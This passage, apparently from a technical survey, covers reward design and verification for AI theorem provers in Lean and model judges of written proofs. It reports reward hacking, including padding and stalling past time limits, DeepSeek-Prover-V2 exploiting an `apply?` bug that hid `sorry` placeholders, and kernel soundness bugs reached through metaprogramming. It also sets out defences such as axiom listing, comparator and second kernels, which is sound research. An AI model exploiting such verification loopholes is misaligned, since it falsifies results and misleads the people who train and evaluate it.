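Padding a failing proof lowers its total score. The five tactics above score −0.35 in total, and adding five that do nothing before the first `omega` would lower this to −0.60. But the update credits each tactic separately, and a harmless tactic gets −0.05 while a failing one gets −0.10. On theorems the prover never proves, this slightly favours harmless tactics over ones that might fail.

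Every tactic in a passing proof scores 1, so adding five useless tactics to a five-tactic proof would raise its total from 5 to 10. If training credited each tactic with all the scores after it, the padded proof would have a large advantage. Under Kim and Yun's rule, a useless tactic gets the same +0.75 as a useful one, so training reinforces any padding in a successful proof, but no more than it reinforces the useful tactics. Their objective also averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token of a longer proof counts for slightly less.

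Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds per attempt. They counted slower proofs as failures but scored the tactics in them 0, which is higher than the −0.05 for a valid tactic in a proof that fails within the limit. A prover that can't prove a theorem therefore gets a slightly better tactic score by choosing tactics slow enough to exceed the limit.

Average proof length stayed stable during training, whether Kim and Yun used outcome rewards, tactic rewards or both. This suggests that the prover did not learn to pad its proofs, as one would expect if padding brings no more reward than useful tactics. Stable length doesn't rule out stalling, because a short proof can time out on a single slow tactic. Some padding existed before training. The untrained model's failed proof of a 1960 olympiad problem ended with nine copies of `assumption`, a tactic that looks for a hypothesis matching the goal. The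 trained model's proof of the same problem had none.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that directly discourages padding in AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad prover. Each tactic subtracts 1 point, so a ten-tactic proof scores −10 and a five-tactic proof −5. A penalty per step can lead a model to stop early, but AlphaProof can't, because an attempt ends only with a proof or a timeout. When a proof splits into independent goals, only the longest branch counts. If one branch takes seven tactics and another takes three, the prover can add four useless tactics to the shorter one without lowering its reward.

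### What tactic rewards added

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 problems. They tested both on MiniF2F, a set of school competition and olympiad problems in Lean, and on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. The table shows the percentage of theorems proved within 64 attempts, with standard deviations.

| Training | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
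|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 17.7 ± 0 |
| Outcome only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 17.6 ± 0.3 |
| Both | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The biggest gain is on MiniF2F, where STP-Lean went from 56.7% to 59.2%. The test set has 244 theorems, so the trained model proved about six more than it did without training and three more than with outcome rewards. On ProofNet, STP-Lean didn't improve at 64 attempts, although it rose from 17.2% to 18.6% at 32 attempts. The untrained models' results also have spreads, so the spreads come at least partly from luck in sampling proofs and may not show how much a second training run would differ.

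Training STP-Lean on tactic scores alone helped little. Kim and Yun explain that such training gives dense feedback but no overall objective, and that it converged too early. The scores still depend on the outcome, however, because a tactic gets 1 only if the whole proof passes.

They also changed one part of the method at a time, again with STP-Lean and 64 attempts.

| Version | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
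|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| −0.10 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| Tactics after the first error judged separately | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| No difficulty baseline | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Credit on all tokens of a tactic | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Credit on the last token | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
| Credit for later tactics as well | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |

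In the second row, every tactic in a failed proof gets −0.10, so Lean's judgment of single tactics no longer affects the reward. The reward depends only on the outcome, with extra weight on the first token of each tactic. This version still reached 58.7% on MiniF2F, about one theorem fewer than the full method, and with 32 attempts it did better, at 57.7% against 57.1%. On ProofNet it did worse at both budgets. Kim and Yun call the difference between the two penalties essential, but much of the gain on MiniF2F seems to come from the extra weight on first tokens rather than from Lean's feedback on each tactic.

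The experiment was also limited to Lean proofs of at most 1,024 tokens, which the models wrote without first reasoning in words, so it is unclear how to score tactics for a prover that reasons at length first. Kim and Yun set the scores by hand and found them somewhat sensitive to the model and dataset. They did not compare their method with a learned PRM, because they knew of no large set of Lean step labels to train one on.

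Other researchers have tried to measure more than validity. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) gives a negative reward for an invalid tactic and a positive one for a tactic that applies, plus a term based on how many goals remain. The number of goals is only a rough guide to progress, because good and bad tactics can change it in the same way. `apply And.intro` turned one goal into two in the proof of "p and q" shown earlier, and it was the right move. `apply dvd_sub` also turns one goal into two, but the proof can't be completed from there.

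*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) kept the reward for success or failure and added bonuses only to successful proofs. A bonus based on the number of tactics helped slightly. Bonuses for how automated the tactics were and for how efficiently they changed the proof state did slightly worse than the success-or-failure reward alone.

### Where formal provers stand

These gains come from provers much weaker than the best current ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a much harder set of university-level problems, by spring 2026. It also reports that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and proved long-standing open Erdős problems in Lean.

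Inexpensive general-purpose models now also beat Kim and Yun's results on MiniF2F without special training. Acharya and colleagues first sampled five proofs per theorem. For the theorems still unproved, they gave the model Lean's error messages and let it continue from the valid part of a failed proof.

| Model | Five samples | With Lean's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.7% | 86.9% |
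| GPT-6 Luna | 61.1% | 82.8% |

One task was to show that a number above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. All five of Haiku's samples failed at the same step, where an automated tactic couldn't prove that the cube root was below 4. The search kept the five steps before it, and the model then proved the bound another way.

The search cost 77 cents for the whole test set with Haiku and $1.36 with Luna. Part of the improvement comes from making more attempts, and removing Lean's error messages reduced the number of theorems proved by only four or five. Still, a model that reads Lean's output can use the failing line, the error message and the remaining goal, whereas Kim and Yun's reward reduces this to one of three numbers.

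### Formal checks on reasoning in words

Few people write their reasoning in Lean, so researchers have tried to formally check arguments in ordinary language. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles with a method called PROOF-R1. In the paper's example, a model concludes that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager, overlooking that Alex is an engineer and that engineers also have access.

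The model first reasons freely in words. It then writes a list of steps in formal notation, each with a conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on, and the rule of logic it uses. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the cited statements, meaning that they can't all be true while the conclusion is false. A program then checks that the step uses the rule it names and doesn't repeat an earlier step, restate what it cites, or state a tautology.

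| Result for a step | Score |
|---|---|
| Badly formed | 0 |
| Well formed, but the conclusion doesn't follow | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the step fails the rule or repetition check | 0.3 |
| Passes every check | 1 |

A step may cite only the puzzle's premises and any conclusions that have already passed. This rule would stop the circular proof of the n³ − n theorem.

PROOF-R1 also traces which steps the final answer depends on, and only those steps receive credit or blame for the answer. A step that reaches a new, valid conclusion still gets a full step score even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Suppose six of eight attempts are right, and a step passes every check. Zhang and colleagues subtract a running average for the same rule, capped at 0.7, from the step's score and multiply the difference by 3. When the average is at the cap, this gives +0.90, and the step's total credit,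 before some further adjustments, is as follows.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step the answer depends on | +1.48 | −0.83 |
| Irrelevant step | +0.90 | +0.90 |

An irrelevant step gets a smaller reward than a useful one when the answer is right, but avoids the penalty when the answer is wrong. Padding could therefore increase the reward on puzzles the model is likely to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of padding. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average response was 354 tokens long before training and 355 after, compared with 836 after ordinary GRPO.

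On ProverQA, a set of such puzzles, that model's accuracy was 3.2 percentage points above the best competing method. The share of its steps that followed from what they cited rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%, but the share that also passed the rule check rose from 18.9% to 41.2%. So the model mainly learned to break its reasoning into steps that match the rules they name. Another model, GLM-Z1-9B, improved more in the logic of its steps. The share that followed from what they cited rose from 82.6% to 95.0%, and the model's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 89.3%.

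### What the translation loses

The solver seems reliable. Zhang and colleagues repeated its checks with a second solver, and the two agreed on all 30,934 steps for which both gave a definite answer. But both solvers checked only the formal list, so the words before it could contain a different argument, or a bad one, without affecting the step scores.

The puzzles' premises also come already translated into logic, and Zhang and colleagues' proof that a verified answer is correct assumes the translation is faithful. They note that such puzzles leave out ambiguity and unstated background knowledge.

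A mathematical proof relies on a lot of background knowledge. "One of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3" is a single step to a reader, but PROOF-R1 allows only one basic rule of logic per step, such as "if A implies B, and A holds, then B holds". Someone would have to supply the facts about integers as premises and split the sentence into many small inferences. The judge would then score the translation, which may have filled a gap in the original proof or introduced an error.

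Another approach is to run the formal checks in advance and train a PRM on the results. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* labelled 40,000 steps this way, half of them wrong. The steps came equally from logic problems and from proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle that check answers to grade-school word problems. The labels are exact, but the PRM then has to apply what it learned to ordinary prose.

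On ProcessBench, which tests finding errors in written solutions, training raised the probability that a process reward model (PRM) scores a correct step higher than a wrong one. The probability rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a PRM built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one built on Qwen 2.5 7B. When the PRMs chose the best of seven solutions to mathematics problems, the gains were under two points. No prover was trained on the PRMs' scores, so these tests don't show how reliable the scores would be if a model were trained to raise them.

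Formal labels can also make a PRM too strict. One problem was to find the integer x that satisfies 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. A solution correctly reached 4.2 < x < 5.44, after rounding 5.444… to two decimals. The rounding doesn't affect the answer, 5, but the step's score fell from 1.00 before formal training to 0.68 after it.

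## What a proof assistant does not check

Lean's kernel checks only that a finished proof term proves a given formal statement. Before that, a person or a model has to write the statement, and software has to turn the prover's file into a proof term. Afterwards, a script converts the kernel's result into a reward. A mistake in any of these steps can give full reward for a proof of the wrong theorem, or for no proof at all.

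### From the theorem to the reward

| Link | What can go wrong | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Intended theorem | It is false or ambiguous | None |
| Formal statement | It differs from the intended theorem | Lean confirms only that it is well formed |
| Proof file | It changes the statement, adds axioms or leaves a gap | None, unless another program compares it with the original statement and lists its axioms |
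| Surrounding software | It reports success for a proof that the kernel never fully checked | None |
| Kernel | It has a bug | The term proves the formal statement from the axioms it uses, if the kernel is correct |

Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A prover can learn to exploit bugs without any bad intentions, because if one of its attempts passes due to a bug, the training update makes similar attempts more probable.

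### When the formal statement is wrong

Kevin Buzzard's November post on Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the real theorem, a, b and c are positive whole numbers, and aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is at least 3. The faulty version allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it should.

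A wrong statement can also be too easy to prove. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at 0, so 2 − 8 is 0. Suppose a translator reversed the subtraction in the example theorem and wrote that 6 divides n − n³ for every natural number n. In ordinary arithmetic, this is just as hard to prove as the original. In Lean, n − n³ is always 0, so the prover only has to show that 6 divides 0.

If a problem's formal statement is false, every honest attempt fails, and GRPO normally learns nothing from the problem. But if the judging software also has a loophole, only attempts that exploit it can earn a reward on that problem, so training on it teaches the prover to cheat. If the statement is too easy instead, the prover can earn full reward for a trick that won't work on the intended theorem.

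Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such faults in five widely used sets of Lean problems, including MiniF2F and ProofNet. They checked 10,318 problems, counting the various versions of each set. Their programs flagged risky patterns, such as division by a value that might be zero, which matters because Lean defines 2/0 as 0. The programs also looked for numbers that disprove a statement and for assumptions that contradict each other.

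They produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that may be harmless, but 398 are defects that a program has confirmed. Half of the confirmed defects are axioms (claims that Lean accepts without proof) in a single dataset, ProverBench. The totals are not error rates, because the same problem can appear in several versions of a dataset.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues then corrected 20 of the defective statements by hand and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Weak statements raise scores instead. Provers scored lower on ProofNet after other researchers repaired statements that were too easy. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is little evidence that the statements are good.

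Capable provers can expose weak statements. Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, solved a version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended, and people noticed the mistake only after Aristotle found a trivial proof. In training, such a proof would receive the same reward as a real solution, so somebody would have to look at it to notice the mistake.

Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the formal statement is wrong. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately distorted the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The distorted version relied on subtraction stopping at 0, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, 3 and 3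 was a real solution only for 6.

Reading the statement may not be enough, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere. The Hodge conjecture is a famous open problem in geometry, and Buzzard's post describes a Lean version that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state it. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

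He considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that its statement is right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that make the theorem false, since a false theorem should have no proof, but weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the Lean code attached to a paper doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reward that depended only on whether the code compiled would give these papers full credit.

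Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar check of the 26 Lean files behind that website's pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Loopholes around the kernel

A prover can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing argument. The file still compiles, but Lean normally gives a warning, so a judging script can reject the proof. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a fact that proves the goal. In older versions of Lean, a bug sometimes caused the tactic to close the goal with a placeholder, without the warning, when it found no such fact.

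DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that it affected at least three of the proofs DeepSeek had claimed, one on MiniF2F and two on PutnamBench. The prover was trained with reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs, so training had probably rewarded it for exploiting the bug.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version does this. They tested it on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, both by sampling whole proofs and by using a search that splits a theorem into subgoals and spends more attempts on those that score well. Part of a subgoal's score is the share of its proofs that compile without a visible `sorry`, so a hidden placeholder raises the score.

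Lean was used to list the axioms that each compiled proof depended on. A hidden placeholder appears in this list as the axiom `sorryAx`.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Still solved after the axiom check | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

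Sampling gained one real solution and four false ones when given four times as many attempts. Search produced more false solutions than sampling, but also more real ones, and Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search procedure for the difference. These figures come from one run of each setting.

The same check found no hidden placeholders in successful proofs by two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, on any of four benchmarks. These results suggest that not every prover finds every loophole, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". It is still sensible to assume this when designing a judge.

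A false pass also corrupts step rewards. Under Kim and Yun's rule, every tactic in a passing proof scores 1, including the one that hid the gap.

The prover can take a more direct shortcut if a problem file contains an axiom that states the theorem, because it can cite the axiom and finish. A dataset that marks unsolved problems with `sorry` has the same weakness, because Lean lets later code cite each statement as if it were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which records a statement without making it available to cite.

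Some tactics run a compiled program and accept its result. `native_decide`, for example, can settle a long calculation much faster than the kernel could, but the proof then depends on Lean's whole compiler. Lean has accepted proofs of false statements because of compiler bugs. But banning the tactic in training would rule out some valid proofs. According to Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on Lean's community forum, Harmonic used `native_decide` in its 2025 olympiad proofs, and Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and found them acceptable.

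Lean is a compiled program, so bugs in its basic functions can also make a bad proof appear finished. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof next to the blue check marks that Lean displays for a finished theorem. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts part of a text, not a flaw in the kernel's rules. The team found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version.

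### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug makes the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. This is the worst kind of fault for a reward because any statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover that learned to derive one could "prove" every theorem in its training set.

Lean's developers released fixes for two such bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean lets a proof file run its own code during compilation, a feature called metaprogramming. Exploiting this bug required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such code could already fake a proof in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, because comparator keeps the prover's code away from the kernel.

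The second bug did affect comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a check on some parts of certain complicated definitions, which let a malformed definition through. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix one hour later.

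The "disproof" had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda performed the check that the official kernel skipped, but the week-old copy used here had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed when Gopinathan made his report. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because that part of its design was copied from the official kernel.

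Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used this episode to question the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also objected to the memory needed to store complete proofs for rechecking, and argued that systems storing them tend to put too much into the kernel.

Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The tests were deliberate, so they don't quite contradict Paulson's point about past errors. But they suggest that a second kernel would often stop a prover that found a bug in the first.

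All of these kernel bugs required metaprogramming, so a prover writing ordinary tactics would be unlikely to trigger them by accident. De Moura rejects a suggestion to restrict metaprogramming in Lean because an attacker could bypass the restriction by writing the compiled files directly, so the kernel must be able to reject bad input by itself. A trainer can still forbid the prover from using custom code as an extra precaution.

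In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. This is only partly reassuring because, as the DeepSeek case shows, a prover can learn to exploit a bug without being asked if it stumbles on one in training and gets rewarded. But that bug was outside the kernel, which remains the most reliable check on proofs available. Its known bugs are rare and hard to reach, and the developers fix them quickly.

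### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | Catches | Misses | Cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing axioms | Hidden placeholders, added axioms, trust in compiled code | Changed statements, kernel bugs, code that tampers with the list | One extra command per accepted proof |
| Comparator | All of these except kernel bugs | A wrong original statement, kernel bugs | A sandboxed build, an export and a second check, plus a trusted statement for each problem |
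| Second kernel | Bugs that the kernels don't share | A wrong statement | Another check of each accepted proof |
| Reading the statement and its definitions | A wrong statement | Subtle mistakes | Human time for each problem |

Listing axioms takes the least effort of these checks, and in Vamshi and Yang's audit it exposed every hidden placeholder in the table. Almost every serious proof uses some of Lean's three standard axioms, so a script should allow those and reject any others. It should allow all three even if an earlier version of Lean listed fewer for the same theorem. After an update, Lean listed one more standard axiom for eight unchanged theorems on Artificial Wasteland's pages.

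The list isn't reliable if the proof file can run its own code. In 2023, Jannis Limperg used metaprogramming to build a proof of a contradiction that didn't show up in the list. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends comparator whenever a proof might be malicious.

Reservoir's *Comparator* describes a tool that takes two files, a trusted one from the trainer containing the statement and one from the prover containing the same statement and a proof. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which is meant to stop their code from affecting anything outside. It exports the results as plain data and checks that the two statements match, including every definition they depend on. It then checks the axioms and runs the exported proof through the kernel again, with nanoda as an optional second check.

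Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the `apply?` bug as an example of a problem comparator doesn't solve. That seems too pessimistic, at least for the proofs Vamshi and Yang found. All of them depended on `sorryAx`, and comparator rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside the permitted list.

When the prover must supply an answer as well as a proof, Comparator can accept an answer that doesn't settle the question. Suppose a task asks whether a conjecture is true, and the prover must give an answer A and prove that the conjecture holds exactly when A does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the prover could define A as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its developers say that a person or another program must always check such answers.

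Second kernels have become easier to use since July. By October, Lean came with four extra kernels and a single command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless the set theory behind the proof is inconsistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The compiler could still introduce a bug, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and verified that the translation follows the same algorithm.

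According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads. That is fast for a library of this size but slow for computing a reward. Checking 10,000 accepted proofs would take almost 12 days if each check included the full library. A trainer could reduce this time by checking many accepted proofs together, since they share the library. Lean's developers are working on letting external kernels check only what is new, partly because the current approach doesn't scale to proofs with tens of millions of lines.

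Even compiling a very large proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He later compiled it on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A person has to read each problem's statement only once, however many attempts the prover makes. At five minutes each, 10,000 short statements would take about 830 hours. A model can help by screening them first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems from datasets with known translation errors. It caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. A trainer with plenty of problems could discard everything the model flags, at the risk of losing many good ones.

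### The written proof beside the Lean proof

Even if every link holds, Lean has verified only the Lean proof. The written proof beside it may use a different argument, or a wrong one.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on the false claim that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0, this product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization and produced a valid proof.

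The same could happen with the n³ − n proof that contains a false step. A translator could replace the claim that 3 divides n or n + 1 with the true claim about three consecutive integers, and Lean would accept the result. If the prover's reward depended on this translation, the written proof would get full reward despite the false step. A stronger translator could make the problem worse, because it could repair more mistakes. It could even ignore the written proof and prove the theorem itself.

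Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in research mathematics too. OpenAI has announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published Lean code with it. One estimate in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

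The difference comes from a sum over all pairs k of whole numbers. The paper's terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, and 3 is the smallest whole-number exponent that makes the sum finite. The Lean proof uses a fourth power, which requires one more derivative. The paper's estimate therefore looks sound, but the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't establish it.

Another mismatch involves a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version contains an extra quantity and uses a substantially different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but does not certify the intermediate results in OpenAI's paper, which need ordinary peer review. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

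*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ten other OpenAI results. According to the audit, a model produced the arguments, people prepared the papers with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean versions. An auditor therefore has to examine how the papers and the code correspond, as well as the conditions of any theorems they import.

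Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this in every case. But their result concerns resolving every possible ambiguity, so it does not rule out useful checks of particular papers. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the derivative estimate with its Lean version, it found the mismatch in less than three and a half minutes.

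## Models as judges of written proofs

Developers use language models as judges to reward the written proof itself at training scale. A model can read the proof as the prover wrote it, so nothing gets lost or repaired in a translation to Lean. But no kernel checks the model's verdict, and the model often accepts flawed proofs.

### How often model judges are right

In ProcessBench, a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution. Only about a tenth of the problems are open-ended, and fairly weak models wrote the solutions, so a high score may be limited evidence that a model can judge proofs. By 2025 the best process reward models seemed close to solving the test, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scoring 78.3.

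For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from 80 recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking every step in 200 of the solutions. They judged 780 of the 1,860 steps to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on these solutions. They scored them with a balanced F1, which is the F1 that ProcessBench uses:

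balanced F1 = 2 × V × W / (V + W)

where V is the share of valid items the judge accepts and W is the share of wrong items it rejects. A judge that accepts 95% of valid steps and rejects 10% of wrong ones has a plain average of 52.5, but its balanced F1 is only 18. Tossing a coin for each step would score 50.

| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
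| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The PRM that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on the same task. The weaker judges failed by marking nearly every step correct.

Any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong, so step 4 of the false-step proof would fail even though it is valid in the sense used earlier. A PRM trained under another convention loses points for this in the first column. The difference in convention can't explain the fall from 78.3 to 37.3, because that task requires finding only the first error.

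More reasoning helped the judges. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score on single steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Newer models still struggle with university mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They also used a model to compare each judge's reasons with the experts'. This model agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. All figures below are percentages.

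| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

With reasons taken into account, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1, at 65.1. The test is harder than a random sample of proofs because Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Training creates a similar selection, since the prover learns to write whatever the judge accepts.

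If one in five of a prover's attempts during training were valid, a judge with GPT-5.5's error rates would accept about 16 valid proofs and 21 flawed ones out of every 100 attempts. More than half of the rewards would then go to flawed proofs.

### The same judge under different instructions

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested two frontier models and four smaller open ones on olympiad proofs that people had graded from 0 to 7. On two of their three datasets, only a 7 counted as correct, so a model was wrong to accept a proof with even one small slip. Accuracy, averaged over valid and flawed proofs, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

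The models differed more in consistency. Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times and counted how often all three agreed. Smaller models were up to 25% less consistent than the frontier models. In GRPO, an unstable verdict gives two equally good proofs different rewards, and the update then favors the proof with the higher reward as if it were better.

Instructions mattered for every model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, mostly because it led the model to reject valid proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found an equally large effect on the open model Qwen3-30B. With a general prompt, the model accepted 87% of the valid proofs, but only 33% of the proofs it accepted were valid. With the strict prompt, it accepted 56% of the valid proofs, and 76% of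 the proofs it accepted were valid. A trainer would probably prefer the strict prompt, because accepting an invalid proof teaches the prover a mistake, which is worse than losing one valid example.

Naik and colleagues also tested whether the smaller models were capable of finding the errors they had missed. They had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write and refine prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, testing them on 140 flawed proofs. This produced 12 prompts, each using a different method to find errors. For example, one tells the model to look for false lemmas, and another tells it to try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs. At least one prompt led the model to the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs, while the harshest prompt alone did so in 108. These counts depend on error descriptions written by GPT-5 Mini, and the team inspected only 15 of those descriptions.

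So the model could recognise almost all of these errors, but no single prompt led it to find them all. Used alone, the prompts were also too strict, and led the model to reject up to 37.3% of valid proofs. The team's final judge makes 12 calls with 8 different prompts and accepts a proof if at least 8 calls approve it. On one of the datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, but used twelve times as many calls.

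### Why a missing reason is harder to judge than a false line

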